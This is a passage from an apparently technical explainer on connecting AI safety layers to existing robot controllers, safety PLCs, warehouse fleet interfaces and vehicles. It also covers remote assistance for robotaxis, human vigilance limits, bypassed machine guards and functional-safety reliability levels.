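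Remembering recent detections can replace some of this perception. Cruise's software last recognised the pedestrian about two seconds before the car set off to pull over. A rule that kept the car still for 30 seconds after any collision, if the software had detected a person nearby in the previous ten seconds, would have prevented that movement without the car having to work out where she had gone. The remote staff, who connected within five seconds, would have had time to intervene. If nobody answered, as could happen in a citywide power cut, the car would need to keep waiting, even while blocking the lane. The rule would not protect a child who crawled under a parked taxi unseen. Protecting the child would require a sensor that covers the ground beneath the taxi.

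## Connecting a safety layer to existing controllers

An AI safety layer usually sends requests to controllers that somebody else installed, perhaps ten years earlier, and rarely drives a motor or applies a brake itself. Those controllers limit what information the layer can get about the machine and what it can make the machine do.

### What is already installed

A factory arm has a robot controller, a cabinet of electronics that runs the arm's program, calculates its path and drives its motors. A safety PLC usually sits beside it. Typically, two processors in the PLC run the same safety program and compare results, and the PLC stops the arm if the results differ. Gate switches, light curtains and laser scanners send the PLC paired signals, so a broken wire shows up as a mismatch. An industrial network carries ordinary traffic such as conveyor commands and box counts.

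In a warehouse, a fleet manager assigns jobs and routes to the mobile robots, while each robot carries its own scanner and stop circuit. In a car, separate electronic units control the brakes and steering. They apply their own limits to any request, for instance by easing the brake on a wheel about to lock.

| Existing part | What an added layer can usually read | What it can usually command |
|---|---|---|
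| Robot controller | Joint positions, speed, program step, faults | A lower speed, a pause, another stored program |
| Safety PLC | A copy of its status, such as "gate open" | A stop, through a spare safety input |
| Safety-rated scanner | Which of its areas is occupied | Nothing directly |
| Industrial network | Ordinary machine data | Ordinary messages, but no safety messages |
| Fleet manager | Each robot's position, job and errors | A new route, a pause, a cancelled job |
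| Brake and steering units | Wheel speeds, steering angle, faults | Braking and steering within the unit's limits |

### Adding a camera to a palletising cell

Suppose a robot arm in a cell built in 2016 stacks boxes on pallets. A fence surrounds it except where the pallets leave, and a laser scanner guards that opening. The arm moves at 2 m/s and takes 0.5 s and 0.5 m to stop. With a reaction time of 0.1 s and allowances of 0.3 m, the separation formula gives a minimum distance of 1.96 m, so the arm has to stop whenever anything comes closer than that.

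The factory now wants a camera system that recognises people and slows the arm before they reach the scanner's area. An integrator, the company that builds robots into working installations, could connect it as follows:

1. The camera computer receives copies of the arm's speed and the scanner's status. It cannot alter the originals.
2. When it recognises a person within 4 m, it asks the normal controller to slow the arm to 0.5 m/s.
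3. If it needs to stop the arm, the request goes through the safety PLC. The PLC lets the arm run only if the gate is closed, the scanner's area is clear and the camera is not requesting a stop. The camera can therefore add a stop but never cancel one.
4. The camera computer sends a pulse each time it finishes processing a new image. If the pulses cease, the arm slows down.
5. The integrator covers the lens, freezes the picture and unplugs the computer, and checks the arm's response each time.

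If somebody walks into the scanner's area, the camera has usually already slowed the arm to 0.5 m/s, so the arm needs only 3 cm to stop instead of 50 cm. The integrator still cannot shrink the scanner's area to the 0.74 m separation that the formula gives for that speed, because the arm will be moving at 2 m/s if the camera misses someone. The camera therefore makes stops gentler but saves no floor space, and people who walk into the area still stop the arm.

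To gain more, the integrator needs a safety-rated check of the arm's speed. When this check confirms that the arm is below 0.5 m/s, the PLC can switch the scanner to the smaller area, and it stops the arm if the speed rises again. A person can then stand 1 m away while the arm works slowly. Before the arm returns to full speed, the PLC switches back to the large area and confirms that it is empty. If the camera misses someone, the arm is at full speed with the large area active, so the mistake causes a stop rather than an injury. Some older controllers offer this speed check only as an option, and a factory that did not buy it would have to fit separate sensors.

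A scanner with an outer warning area could also slow the arm, without AI. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners in six other countries, advises owners to consider such established methods first. Unlike the scanner, the camera can tell people from other things. Suppose 240 mobile robots and 60 people pass the cell in an eight-hour shift, and each slowdown holds the arm at a quarter of its speed for 10 s. Slowing for everything the scanner detects would lose 37.5 minutes of production, while using the camera to slow only for people would lose 7.5 minutes.

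### Closed interfaces

Robot makers decide which commands their controllers accept from outside. If the palletising arm's controller accepts only a speed setting, a pause and a choice of stored programs, the arm cannot use many of the filters described earlier. A filter that slows the arm along its planned path could work through the speed setting, though with a longer delay than in Römer and colleagues' tests. A barrier filter like the one on Muraccioli and colleagues' humanoid would not work, because it needs direct access to the motor commands.

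Makers have good reason to restrict access, because they can no longer vouch for a robot arm's stopping distance if outside software can set its motor torques. Integrators sometimes reverse-engineer undocumented messages, but the maker's next software update may change them.

Buyers have more influence over suppliers before they sign a contract than after. CISA advises them to have suppliers disclose which AI features a device contains and where the models run. It also recommends asking whether the device can work without a constant internet connection, and letting the operator switch AI features off. For older equipment, it warns that the lack of standard data formats makes an AI system harder to connect, and that the system may be too slow for the process.

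### Safety messages on ordinary networks

Safety signals once needed their own wires, but they now often share a cable with ordinary traffic through protocols such as PROFIsafe and Safety over EtherCAT. These protocols are designed for networks that may lose, delay, repeat or corrupt any message, so the safety devices at each end do the checking. Every message carries a counter, a checksum and information that identifies the connection. The receiver also runs a timer and brings the machine to its safe state if no valid message arrives in time.

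The timer's setting affects both safety and production. Suppose a wireless emergency stop sends a message every 20 ms, and one message in 100 is lost at random. If the robot stops after three missing messages in a row, it will stop falsely about every 5.6 hours. If it waits for five, false stops will be years apart, but the robot will react 40 ms later. At the closing speed of 2.6 m/s used earlier, that adds about 10 cm to the required separation. Real radio losses come in bursts, so five in a row would happen far more often than calculated here.

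### Mixed fleets and VDA 5050

A warehouse may use one fleet manager to control robots from several makers. VDA 5050, an interface from two German industry associations, gives the manager and the robots a common message format. One of the two, the car industry association VDA (2026), announced version 3.0 in April as the first to account for robots that plan their own paths. According to The Robot Report, this version includes zones that a robot may not enter, must cross in one direction or needs permission to use.

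A safety layer that works through this interface can influence robot traffic, but it cannot reliably stop a robot. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) states that it is not a safety standard. Orders travel over a wireless network on a "best effort" basis, so the sender does not automatically resend lost messages. VDA calls the procedure for cancelling an order unreliable for the same reason. Even if the cancellation arrives, a robot that follows fixed lines may continue to the next suitable stopping point.

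The fleet manager releases each route in stages, and a robot that loses its connection keeps driving to the end of the released part. If that part is 20 m long, a robot at 2 m/s keeps going for about ten seconds. Releasing only 4 m at a time would shorten this, but a robot that needs 1 m to brake would then have to receive its next release within 1.5 s or begin to slow down, so a weak radio signal would cause many stops.

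Robots in a mixed fleet also differ in which features they support. Zones are optional in version 3.0, and changes between major versions can break compatibility, so when a safety layer closes an aisle, some robots may not receive the zone. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which leads the interface's development, says in *What is the VDA 5050?* that robots must still meet local safety standards. Each robot therefore needs its own scanner and brakes, and a building-wide stop needs a safety-rated connection in addition to the fleet manager.

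### The integrator's duties

Someone has to be responsible for how the old and new parts work together. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) explains that the first part of ISO 10218 applies to robot manufacturers and the second to integrators. In the second part, ISO (2025) defines the complete machine as the robot, its tool, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting equipment. A camera that changes how the task runs is therefore part of the machine, even if it never touches the robot's hardware.

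The integrator starts with a risk assessment, then handles design, installation, testing and the instructions for the factory. The standard has specific clauses on which machines each emergency stop must cover, the settings of safety functions and the muting of protective devices. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. In the palletising cell, for example, workers who have repeatedly seen the arm slow down for them may begin to rely on it slowing, although only the scanner can guarantee a stop.

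ISO notes that a user can also take on any of the other roles, so a factory whose own staff install the camera has the integrator's duties. European machinery law may add further duties.

Part 2 excludes places where the public has access and the driving hazards of mobile platforms that carry an arm. A warehouse robot with an arm therefore needs at least one further standard to cover its movement around the building.

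### When two safety layers disagree

In the palletising cell, the arm follows the more cautious command. If the scanner detects something and the camera reports a clear area, the arm stops. This rule is easy to test, but a false alarm from either system stops the arm.

Other designs let one layer override another's protective slowdowns and stops. In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, a set of safety hardware and software. One example design uses it for driverless forklifts that load trailers. NVIDIA says that a forklift's own sensors can mistake cargo and trailer walls for obstacles, which makes the forklift crawl or stop. In this design, cameras around the loading bay look for people. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras find nobody in the loading area, the system temporarily mutes the forklift's onboard safety system. It turns the safety system back on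 if a worker enters, or if a camera's view becomes blocked or unlike the images used in training.

Safety depends much more on the cameras in this design than on the one in the palletising cell. If they miss a person while the onboard system is muted, the forklift's normal protection is unavailable. The cameras and their software therefore need to be at least as dependable as the sensors they switch off. A check for unusual images helps when steam covers a lens, but a neural network can also miss a worker in an ordinary image.

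The NVIDIA software discards reports that arrive with a long delay, so that decisions use recent data. If it discards a late report that a worker has entered the area, the forklift could continue without its onboard protection. An integrator should make sure that the protection turns back on when there are no fresh reports. Even with a prompt report, if the protection returns one second after the worker enters the area, the worker has already walked 1.6 m, and the forklift still has to stop.

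NVIDIA claims that the design improves throughput and safety coverage, but gives no measurements of either. It also says that the certification body TÜV Rheinland has inspected the example as a safety concept, which is not the same as certifying a working loading bay.

Fort Robotics, a Philadelphia company, makes controllers that combine information from a robot and the devices around it. Its chief executive, Samuel Reeves, told the Wall Street Journal, in the report that Mint carried, that this information must be trustworthy enough for a robot to base safety decisions on it. A camera that only slows an arm does not have to be as trustworthy.

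### Bought and purpose-built vehicles

When a company adds a driverless system to a car it has bought, instead of designing the two together, the system may have to send its requests through an interface made for driver assistance. Suppose the brake unit accepts no more than 3.5 m/s² through that interface, half the hard braking rate assumed earlier. The car then needs 120 m instead of 60 m to stop from 65 mph. A safety layer that assumes full braking would underestimate the stopping distance, as the warehouse robot did on the wet floor.

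An ordinary car also relies on the driver as a backup. If the power steering fails, a driver can usually still turn the wheel with more effort. If a driver-assistance computer stops sending commands, the brake unit may end its automatic braking and leave the rest to the driver, a response that could be fatal in a driverless taxi.

Engineers who design the vehicle and the driverless system together can include backup brakes and steering with their own power supply. They can also make the brake unit stop the car if the main computer fails, and fit a sensor that covers the ground under the vehicle. But a purpose-built vehicle lacks the long road record of a mass-produced car's brakes and steering. A carmaker can combine some of these advantages by supplying an existing model with duplicate brakes and a documented interface, if it warns the driverless company before changing the software for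 the brakes or the interface.

### What an intruder could do with the connection

An intruder can interfere with a machine through the same connection that a monitor uses to intervene. CISA therefore prefers designs in which the plant's network pushes data out to the AI system, and the AI system has no permanent access back in. This suits software that predicts when a bearing will wear out, but a safety layer that must slow a machine needs some way to send commands back.

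In the palletising cell, that route could be as narrow as two signals, one for "slow" and one for "stop". Somebody who took over the camera computer could then halt production but could not raise the arm's speed or switch off the scanner. If the integrator had instead given the computer a login to the robot controller, the intruder might rewrite the robot's program. In the forklift example, the intruder could try to mute the onboard protection.

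Even a connection that can only stop machines can be dangerous in traffic. An intruder who could stop a whole taxi fleet could repeat what happened in Wuhan, so the operator has to verify who sent each stop command and limit how many cars it can reach at once.

Safety protocols for networks offer little defence against attackers, because their checksums are designed to catch accidental errors. An attacker with network access who knows the protocol may be able to calculate a valid checksum. VDA 5050 leaves security to the people who configure its message server. A warehouse that configures the server carelessly could let anyone on its wireless network send orders to the robots.

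CISA's guidance on operational technology (programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment) says that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions." Smaller predictive models can be used close to the machines, but owners should define when the plant will revert to conventional automation or manual control. In the palletising cell, unplugging the camera computer slows the arm, but the scanner and the safety PLC still protect people as they did in 2016. To run the arm at full speed without the camera, staff need an approved way to switch off this slowdown. The guidance also recommends testing on separate equipment first and recording the AI's actions under its own identity.

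CISA advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because of delays. This advice fits moving machines badly because a person has time to approve a new conveyor speed but not a slowdown in the half second before a worker reaches the arm. In that half second, the scanner and the safety PLC have to check the AI. The guidance is voluntary and addresses operators of critical infrastructure such as water and power plants, so a warehouse owner may never have read it.

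The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 added cybersecurity requirements to both parts. In the part for manufacturers, ISO (2025) limits these to what affects the safety of industrial robots. That would cover an attack that changes a speed limit, but probably not the theft of production data. Both parts address cybersecurity in the machine's design and in its instruction handbook, which the integrator can check before connecting a camera computer to a robot.

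### Safety and AI on one chip

Some of the separate safety PLC's work may eventually move to the AI's own computer. NVIDIA's IGX Thor, the hardware behind Halos, puts AI processors and a "Functional Safety Island" on the same chip. According to NVIDIA, the island has its own power, clock, inputs and outputs, and is physically isolated from the part that runs the AI. In the forklift example, the island uses reports from the AI to decide whether to stop the forklift or mute its protection.

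The short connection lets the safety program use much more information than a scanner's "occupied" or "clear". But the island could work perfectly and still act on a false report that nobody is there. NVIDIA describes the island as capable of safety integrity level (SIL) 3 and the protocol that links it to sensors as SIL 2. SIL is a grade for safety functions, similar to the performance level. A complete safety function is no more dependable than its weakest part, which here may well be the neural network that recognises people.

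Functions that share a chip can also fail together, for example if the chip overheats or has a manufacturing defect. NVIDIA lists monitors for temperature, voltage and clock faults, and its design adds a separate safety microcontroller, so the safety functions do not depend entirely on one chip.

Agility is the first company to use parts of Halos, which it uses in the system that detects people for its humanoid robot, Digit. Certification was incomplete when NVIDIA launched the product. Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026) reported that TÜV Rheinland was inspecting the hardware and software for "certification readiness". Another body, TÜV SÜD, had certified the core software under ISO 26262, a standard for cars. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* refers readers to current certification documents for the configuration and scope they cover.

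NVIDIA also runs a laboratory that checks whether other companies have integrated Halos correctly. The US accreditation board ANAB has accredited the laboratory, and the head of ANAB's parent organisation says this confirms its competence and impartiality. But NVIDIA supplies the parts the laboratory inspects, and the laboratory's certificate is only a step towards certification by an outside body. A factory that buys a humanoid built with Halos should ask for the outside body's certificate for the whole robot.

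## Human supervisors and remote assistance

Many fallbacks ultimately rely on a person to understand what has happened and act before waiting becomes dangerous. Four kinds of worker do this job.

| Role | What the person sees | Time to act | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver in the vehicle | The road itself and the car's display | A few seconds at most, often with no warning | Steering, braking and speed |
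| Remote assistant | Camera images and a question from the car | Seconds to minutes, while the car waits or drives itself | An answer or a suggested path, which the car may reject |
| Remote driver | Delayed video | Continuous control, with every correction arriving late | Steering and speed, usually at low speed |
| Worker beside a robot | The robot, its load and the people nearby | About a second if the robot is within reach | Stop button, enabling switch, restart |

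The worker beside the robot often has the least time to react. If the worker takes one second to notice a wrong movement and release the enabling switch, an arm moving at the manual-mode limit of 250 mm/s travels 25 cm before it begins to stop, and an arm moving at 2 m/s travels 2 m. If the worker isn't holding a switch and the stop button is three metres away, walking to it adds almost two seconds.

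Experience also helps a supervisor less when the arm has a learned controller. A conventional arm repeats one path thousands of times, so people who work with it soon notice when it deviates. A learned controller may choose a slightly different path each time, so an odd movement may not be a sign of a fault.

Remote assistance and remote driving are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. In a letter to Waymo, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) argued that giving a car specific directives can look much like operating it. For example, an assistant who draws a path round a parked lorry does part of the steering. With remote assistance, however, the car checks the path and handles its own braking, so a lost connection does not leave it without a driver.

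### What seven companies told a US senator

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American companies 14 questions in February 2026. The table combines their letters with later answers in his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published that March.

| Company | Where the staff work | One-way network delay | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
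| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, worst case 500 ms | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | No, apart from a 2 mph tool for emergencies |
| Zoox | United States | Worst case 333 ms | No |

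Waymo built a tool for cars stuck partly in a fast lane. It let a specially trained employee prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, using fixed steering angles. As of February, nobody had used it outside training.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Without that figure, outsiders cannot work out how busy the assistants are or how much the cars depend on them. Motional did write in its letter that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. But Motional does not give the totals, so the number of these requests may have fallen by less than the share did.

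According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. About half work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Markey's office objects that road rules differ between countries. Waymo replies that it trains the Philippine staff on local American rules, retrains them every six months and has a US team handle collisions. The other companies in the investigation have no staff abroad and require a US licence, though Motional exempts a few people who cannot get one because of a disability.

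Aurora's staff work 12-hour day or night shifts, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), while May Mobility's shifts last 7 hours 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Both companies keep personal phones away from the desks.

Markey compared the assistants to aircraft dispatchers, who need a licence. Waymo rejects the comparison because dispatchers follow a flight throughout, while its assistants answer one request and then wait for the next, which may come from another car. The assistants therefore don't have to watch for hours, but they join each scene without having seen what led up to it.

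### Whether a quarter of a second matters

A round trip over Waymo's connection takes about 0.2 s longer from the Philippines than from a US centre. If an assistant needs ten seconds to look at the images, understand the question and answer it, the whole exchange takes 10.3 s from the US and 10.5 s from the Philippines. The difference hardly matters if the car is standing still or can drive on safely while it waits.

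Markey's office is more worried, warning that an assistant may give outdated guidance. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. Driving and assistance need different limits because a remote driver corrects the steering continuously, so the delay makes every correction late, while an assistant's answer is often about something that stays the same for minutes, such as a closed road.

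Old information can still mislead an assistant. A gap in traffic may close during the ten seconds the assistant takes to answer, a much longer delay than the network's. The car therefore has to check a suggested path against its own sensor data when it sets off. Waymo describes a car that waited before following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

Every company in the investigation said its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo tests this with each software release, and it wrote in its letter that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests for help before an assistant answers.

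### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

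Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the taxi moved. But the taxi had been the first vehicle to stop, and it passed the bus only after requesting remote assistance.

Markey's office says the case casts doubt on the claim that cars will ignore dangerous advice. The office also asks whether the assistant had a US licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the images. The assistant worked in Novi, Michigan, so the longer delay from the Philippines cannot explain the answer "No". A delay of a fraction of a second would not have mattered much anyway, since the bus was stationary with its signals on. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause or explained why the assistant gave that answer.

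The incident is compatible with Waymo's claim that its cars can reject advice, but it shows a limit of that safeguard. A car can reject a path that runs into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. In this incident, the car requested help because its software could not confidently interpret the bus's signals, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. The road past the bus was empty and looked drivable, but a child might have stepped into it.

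A safer design would check a "No" more strictly than a "Yes", because a "Yes" only delays the car by perhaps half a minute, while a "No" sends it past a place where children may be crossing. The software could require a second assistant to confirm a "No", or keep the car still until the arms fold in. A second opinion would help less if both people saw the same blurred or badly angled image.

Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin at least two dozen times by late January, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo's safety chief pointed out that human drivers there had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. Comparing the two rates would require knowing how often each group encountered a stopped bus. The NTSB is also examining an incident on 25 March in which a Waymo car passed a stopped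 bus, and in November Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that regulators had opened a query into Waymo's recall.

### How many assistants a fleet needs

The companies keep the figures for this calculation secret, so the ones below are assumptions. Suppose each of 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour and each request takes 30 s. The average number of busy assistants is

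3,000 × 30 s ÷ 3,600 s = 25

Twenty-five assistants would not be enough, because requests arrive unevenly and a queue that forms in a busy minute would not reliably clear. If requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives each car a one-in-four chance of waiting with 30 assistants. Cars that had to wait would wait six seconds on average. With 70 assistants who could all handle any request, almost no car would wait.

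Now suppose that something affects the whole city, and 800 cars ask within five minutes. Each request takes two minutes because the situation is unusual. To keep up, the company needs

800 × 2 min ÷ 5 min = 320 assistants

With 70 remote assistants on duty, clearing the requests would take about 23 minutes. The last cars in the queue would wait more than 15 minutes, perhaps in a junction. Waymo's staff similarly received requests faster than they could handle them during the San Francisco power cut.

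Better software can make this problem worse. If each car needed help only once in ten hours, an average of 2.5 assistants would be busy, and a company might decide that ten on duty were enough. Those ten would take 2 hours 40 minutes to clear the same 800 requests. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen and that it will adjust staffing accordingly. A company that staffs for the average rate saves money on ordinary days but has fewer spare assistants during a power cut.

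Hiring 320 people to wait for a rare emergency is unrealistic. Reducing the number of requests would be better, and Waymo has tried to do this by giving its cars information about power cuts. Zoox says in its letter that it monitors how busy its staff are and can make fewer robotaxis available. That helps if demand builds slowly, but it does nothing for 800 cars already on the road.

The number on duty is also much smaller than the number employed. If each assistant works 35 hours a week, staffing 70 desks around the clock takes 336 people, not counting cover for holidays and illness. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* wrongly gives 70 as the total workforce. It also puts Waymo's fleet at more than 3,800, so the ratio has probably changed since February.

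The assumed fleet would make 72,000 requests a day, so if assistants answered one in 10,000 incorrectly, they would make about seven errors a day. Most might concern something harmless, such as whether a seat is clean, but a few could concern school buses. Waymo measures its assistants by correctness and handling time, and removes them from live work immediately after a mistake. Timing them still gives them a reason to hurry, so the company should not time answers to questions where an error could injure someone.

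### Driving from a distance

Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car directly as a last resort, for example to free one that is blocking traffic. The operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and only after the software has checked the connection and the car's condition. The software then limits the speed to 10 mph.

By October 2026, Tesla had reported 36 robotaxi incidents, including five crashes under remote control (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*). One operator drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. Another hit a barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In August, a car in a tight gap between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV touched the SUV at 0.4 mph, and another hit a dumpster at about 1 mph.

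Lambert notes that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, as expected, since crash reports leave out the takeovers that went well. Tesla does not disclose how many went well, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate. Operators also take over only where the car has already failed, and these are some of the hardest places to drive.

Network delay probably had little to do with the slowest crash. At 0.4 mph, a car moves about 5 cm in 300 ms, so the operator more likely misjudged the gap on the screen. In the same time, a car moves 1.3 m at 10 mph and almost 9 m at 65 mph. *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving?* (Neumeier et al., 2019), the simulator study that Markey's office cites, found that its 28 participants drove worse with a delay of about 300 ms. Drivers in a simulator don't fear hitting a real person, so the result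 is a reason for caution but doesn't show that remote driving is safe below 300 ms.

A low speed limit reduces the effect of delay and the force of most collisions, but it would not protect someone lying under the car. When a remote driver connects after an accident, the car should therefore show them any pedestrian it has recently detected.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

A safety driver has full control and no network delay, but may have nothing to do for hours. Mackworth (1948) studied this kind of work in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, in which people watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and had to report its rare jumps of twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. A road is more interesting than a blank dial, but a safety driver also has to watch for something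 that almost never happens.

The best-known failure of this arrangement happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car driving itself at night killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 s before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and relied on the safety driver to step in.

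The driver was looking at her phone until about one second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, but it also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers. A few months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one. Today's driverless taxis have no safety driver, but an employee who watches a row of humanoid robots could be distracted in the same way.

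Keeping people's eyes on the road does not ensure that they will intervene in time. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had drivers supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the lane. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed into the obstacle while looking straight at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. They had been told about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their attention on the road.

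Even a driver who knows that the machine has failed needs time to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found an average of about 2.7 s between the takeover request and the driver's first action. A car at 65 mph travels 78 m in that time. Some responses are much slower. In a simulator study, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured times from 1.9 to 25.7 s when drivers could choose when to take over.

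Drivers can take hold of the wheel faster than they can understand the traffic around them. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, showed 34 people short videos of a three-lane road and asked them to reconstruct the final scene. They placed the other cars more accurately as the videos lengthened, up to 7 to 12 s, and their speed estimates were still improving at 20 s. The participants were watching animations rather than driving, but a remote assistant who connects to an unfamiliar street faces a similar task, so an answer given after two seconds may be a guess.

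### Guards that workers bypass

Factory workers sometimes bypass safeguards deliberately. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, a 2006 German survey published by the accident insurers' federation HVBG, estimated that workers bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or at times. The figure is twenty years old, depends on what people were willing to report and does not describe robot cells specifically. It is still far too high for a risk assessment to assume that every guard will stay in use.

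Workers usually bypass safety interlocks because the interlocks slow their work. Suppose a robot cell jams ten times in a shift. Clearing a jam takes three minutes if the worker stops the robot, opens the gate and restarts everything, but only 30 s if he has taped a spare key into the gate switch. The bypass saves him 25 minutes a shift, so discipline alone is unlikely to prevent it, particularly if his supervisor is counting pallets.

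A switch that accepts only its own coded key makes this trick harder. Removing the reason for the trick works better, for instance by fitting a hatch through which staff can clear the jam without entering the cell. Under the EU machinery regulation, guards must not be easy to bypass and, where possible, must let staff do essential work without removing them.

Staff may bypass AI checks in new ways, such as raising a failure detector's threshold, approving every refused plan or moving a camera that keeps slowing the arm. A log of overrides would reveal much of this if someone read it and asked why one shift overrides ten times as often as another.

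Too many alarms unintentionally have a similar effect. According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994. That is one every 2.4 seconds, too fast for anyone to investigate each one. EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems used in the process industries, treats an average of one alarm per operator every ten minutes as manageable in normal operation.

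The failure detector in the earlier humanoid example would exceed that limit with a single robot. If its 80 alarms a day all fall within an eight-hour shift, one sounds every six minutes. A supervisor with five such robots would hear one every 72 s, and 60% of them would be false. The robots should therefore handle ordinary failures, such as a dropped bracket, themselves and call the supervisor only when a person needs to make a decision.

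### Which decisions can wait for a person

A human can help only if the machine can stay safe until they respond. A car cannot wait for someone outside it before braking for a pedestrian, because a remote person needs at least several seconds to understand the scene. Waymo acknowledges in its letter that its assistants are not there to prevent imminent collisions.

| Decision | Time available | How to divide it |
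|---|---|---|
| Braking for a person | Under a second to a few seconds | The machine decides alone |
| Responding to a lost connection | Seconds | The machine decides alone |
| Moving after a collision | Seconds to about half a minute, depending on traffic | The machine holds still while a person looks |
| Passing a bus with unclear signals | As long as the car can wait | A person may answer, but the car waits if in doubt |
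| Finding a way round roadworks | Minutes, if the car has stopped safely | A person suggests a path and the car checks it |
| Restarting a robot after someone has entered its area | No fixed limit | A person checks the area before allowing the restart |

The collision is the most difficult of these. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already dragging the pedestrian. According to Waymo's letter, its cars will pull over after a collision with or without an assistant's confirmation. This avoids leaving a car in traffic if nobody answers. But a car that pulls over without first confirming that nobody is underneath could repeat Cruise's mistake, and even an alert that reached the staff in 100 ms would not give them time to prevent it.

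When there is more time for a decision, the machine should stay in a safe state until a human answers, and it needs a safe default in case no one does.

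## Showing that a safety function is reliable enough

A person needs seconds to understand a scene, so the machine's own safety function has to act when a worker steps in front of a moving robot arm. That function must almost never fail, and functional-safety standards set a numerical limit on its failure rate. Engineers can routinely show that a gate switch meets this limit, but showing it for a neural network is very hard.

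### Performance levels and integrity levels

ISO 13849 grades the safety functions of machines from performance level (PL) a to PL e. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. For functions that a machine needs often or all the time, both standards limit the average number of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act, for example when a scanner can no longer stop an arm. The failed scanner leads to an injury only if a person comes within the arm's reach before anyone notices the fault.

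| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Similar SIL | Average time between failures at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | None | 1.1 years |
| PL b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | SIL 1 | 11 years |
| PL c | 1 to 3 in a million | SIL 1 | 38 years |
| PL d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | SIL 2 | 114 years |
| PL e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | SIL 3 | 1,140 years |

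Designers choose the required performance level (PL) by considering how badly the machine could injure someone, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could get out of the way. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 made PL d the default for most safety functions of industrial robots. If 1,000 arms ran continuously at the highest failure rate PL d allows, one safety function would fail dangerously about every six weeks.

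These rates mainly describe hardware, such as relays that wear out and chips that break. Software does not wear out, but every copy contains the same mistakes. The standards therefore set requirements for how engineers specify, write, review and test it. Neither approach suits a neural network well, because it has no parts with known failure rates and no readable program for a reviewer to check line by line.

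### Ten images a second

Suppose a network decides from camera images whether to stop an arm. At ten images a second, it makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If every wrong decision were dangerous and independent of the others, PL d would allow

1 in a million ÷ 36,000 ≈ 3 errors in 100 billion images

This is stricter than necessary, because a person is in danger only some of the time. If somebody is near the arm for 36 seconds an hour, only 360 images matter in that hour, and the network is allowed to miss the person in about 3 of every billion such images. The learned collision predictor described earlier missed 14% of collisions.

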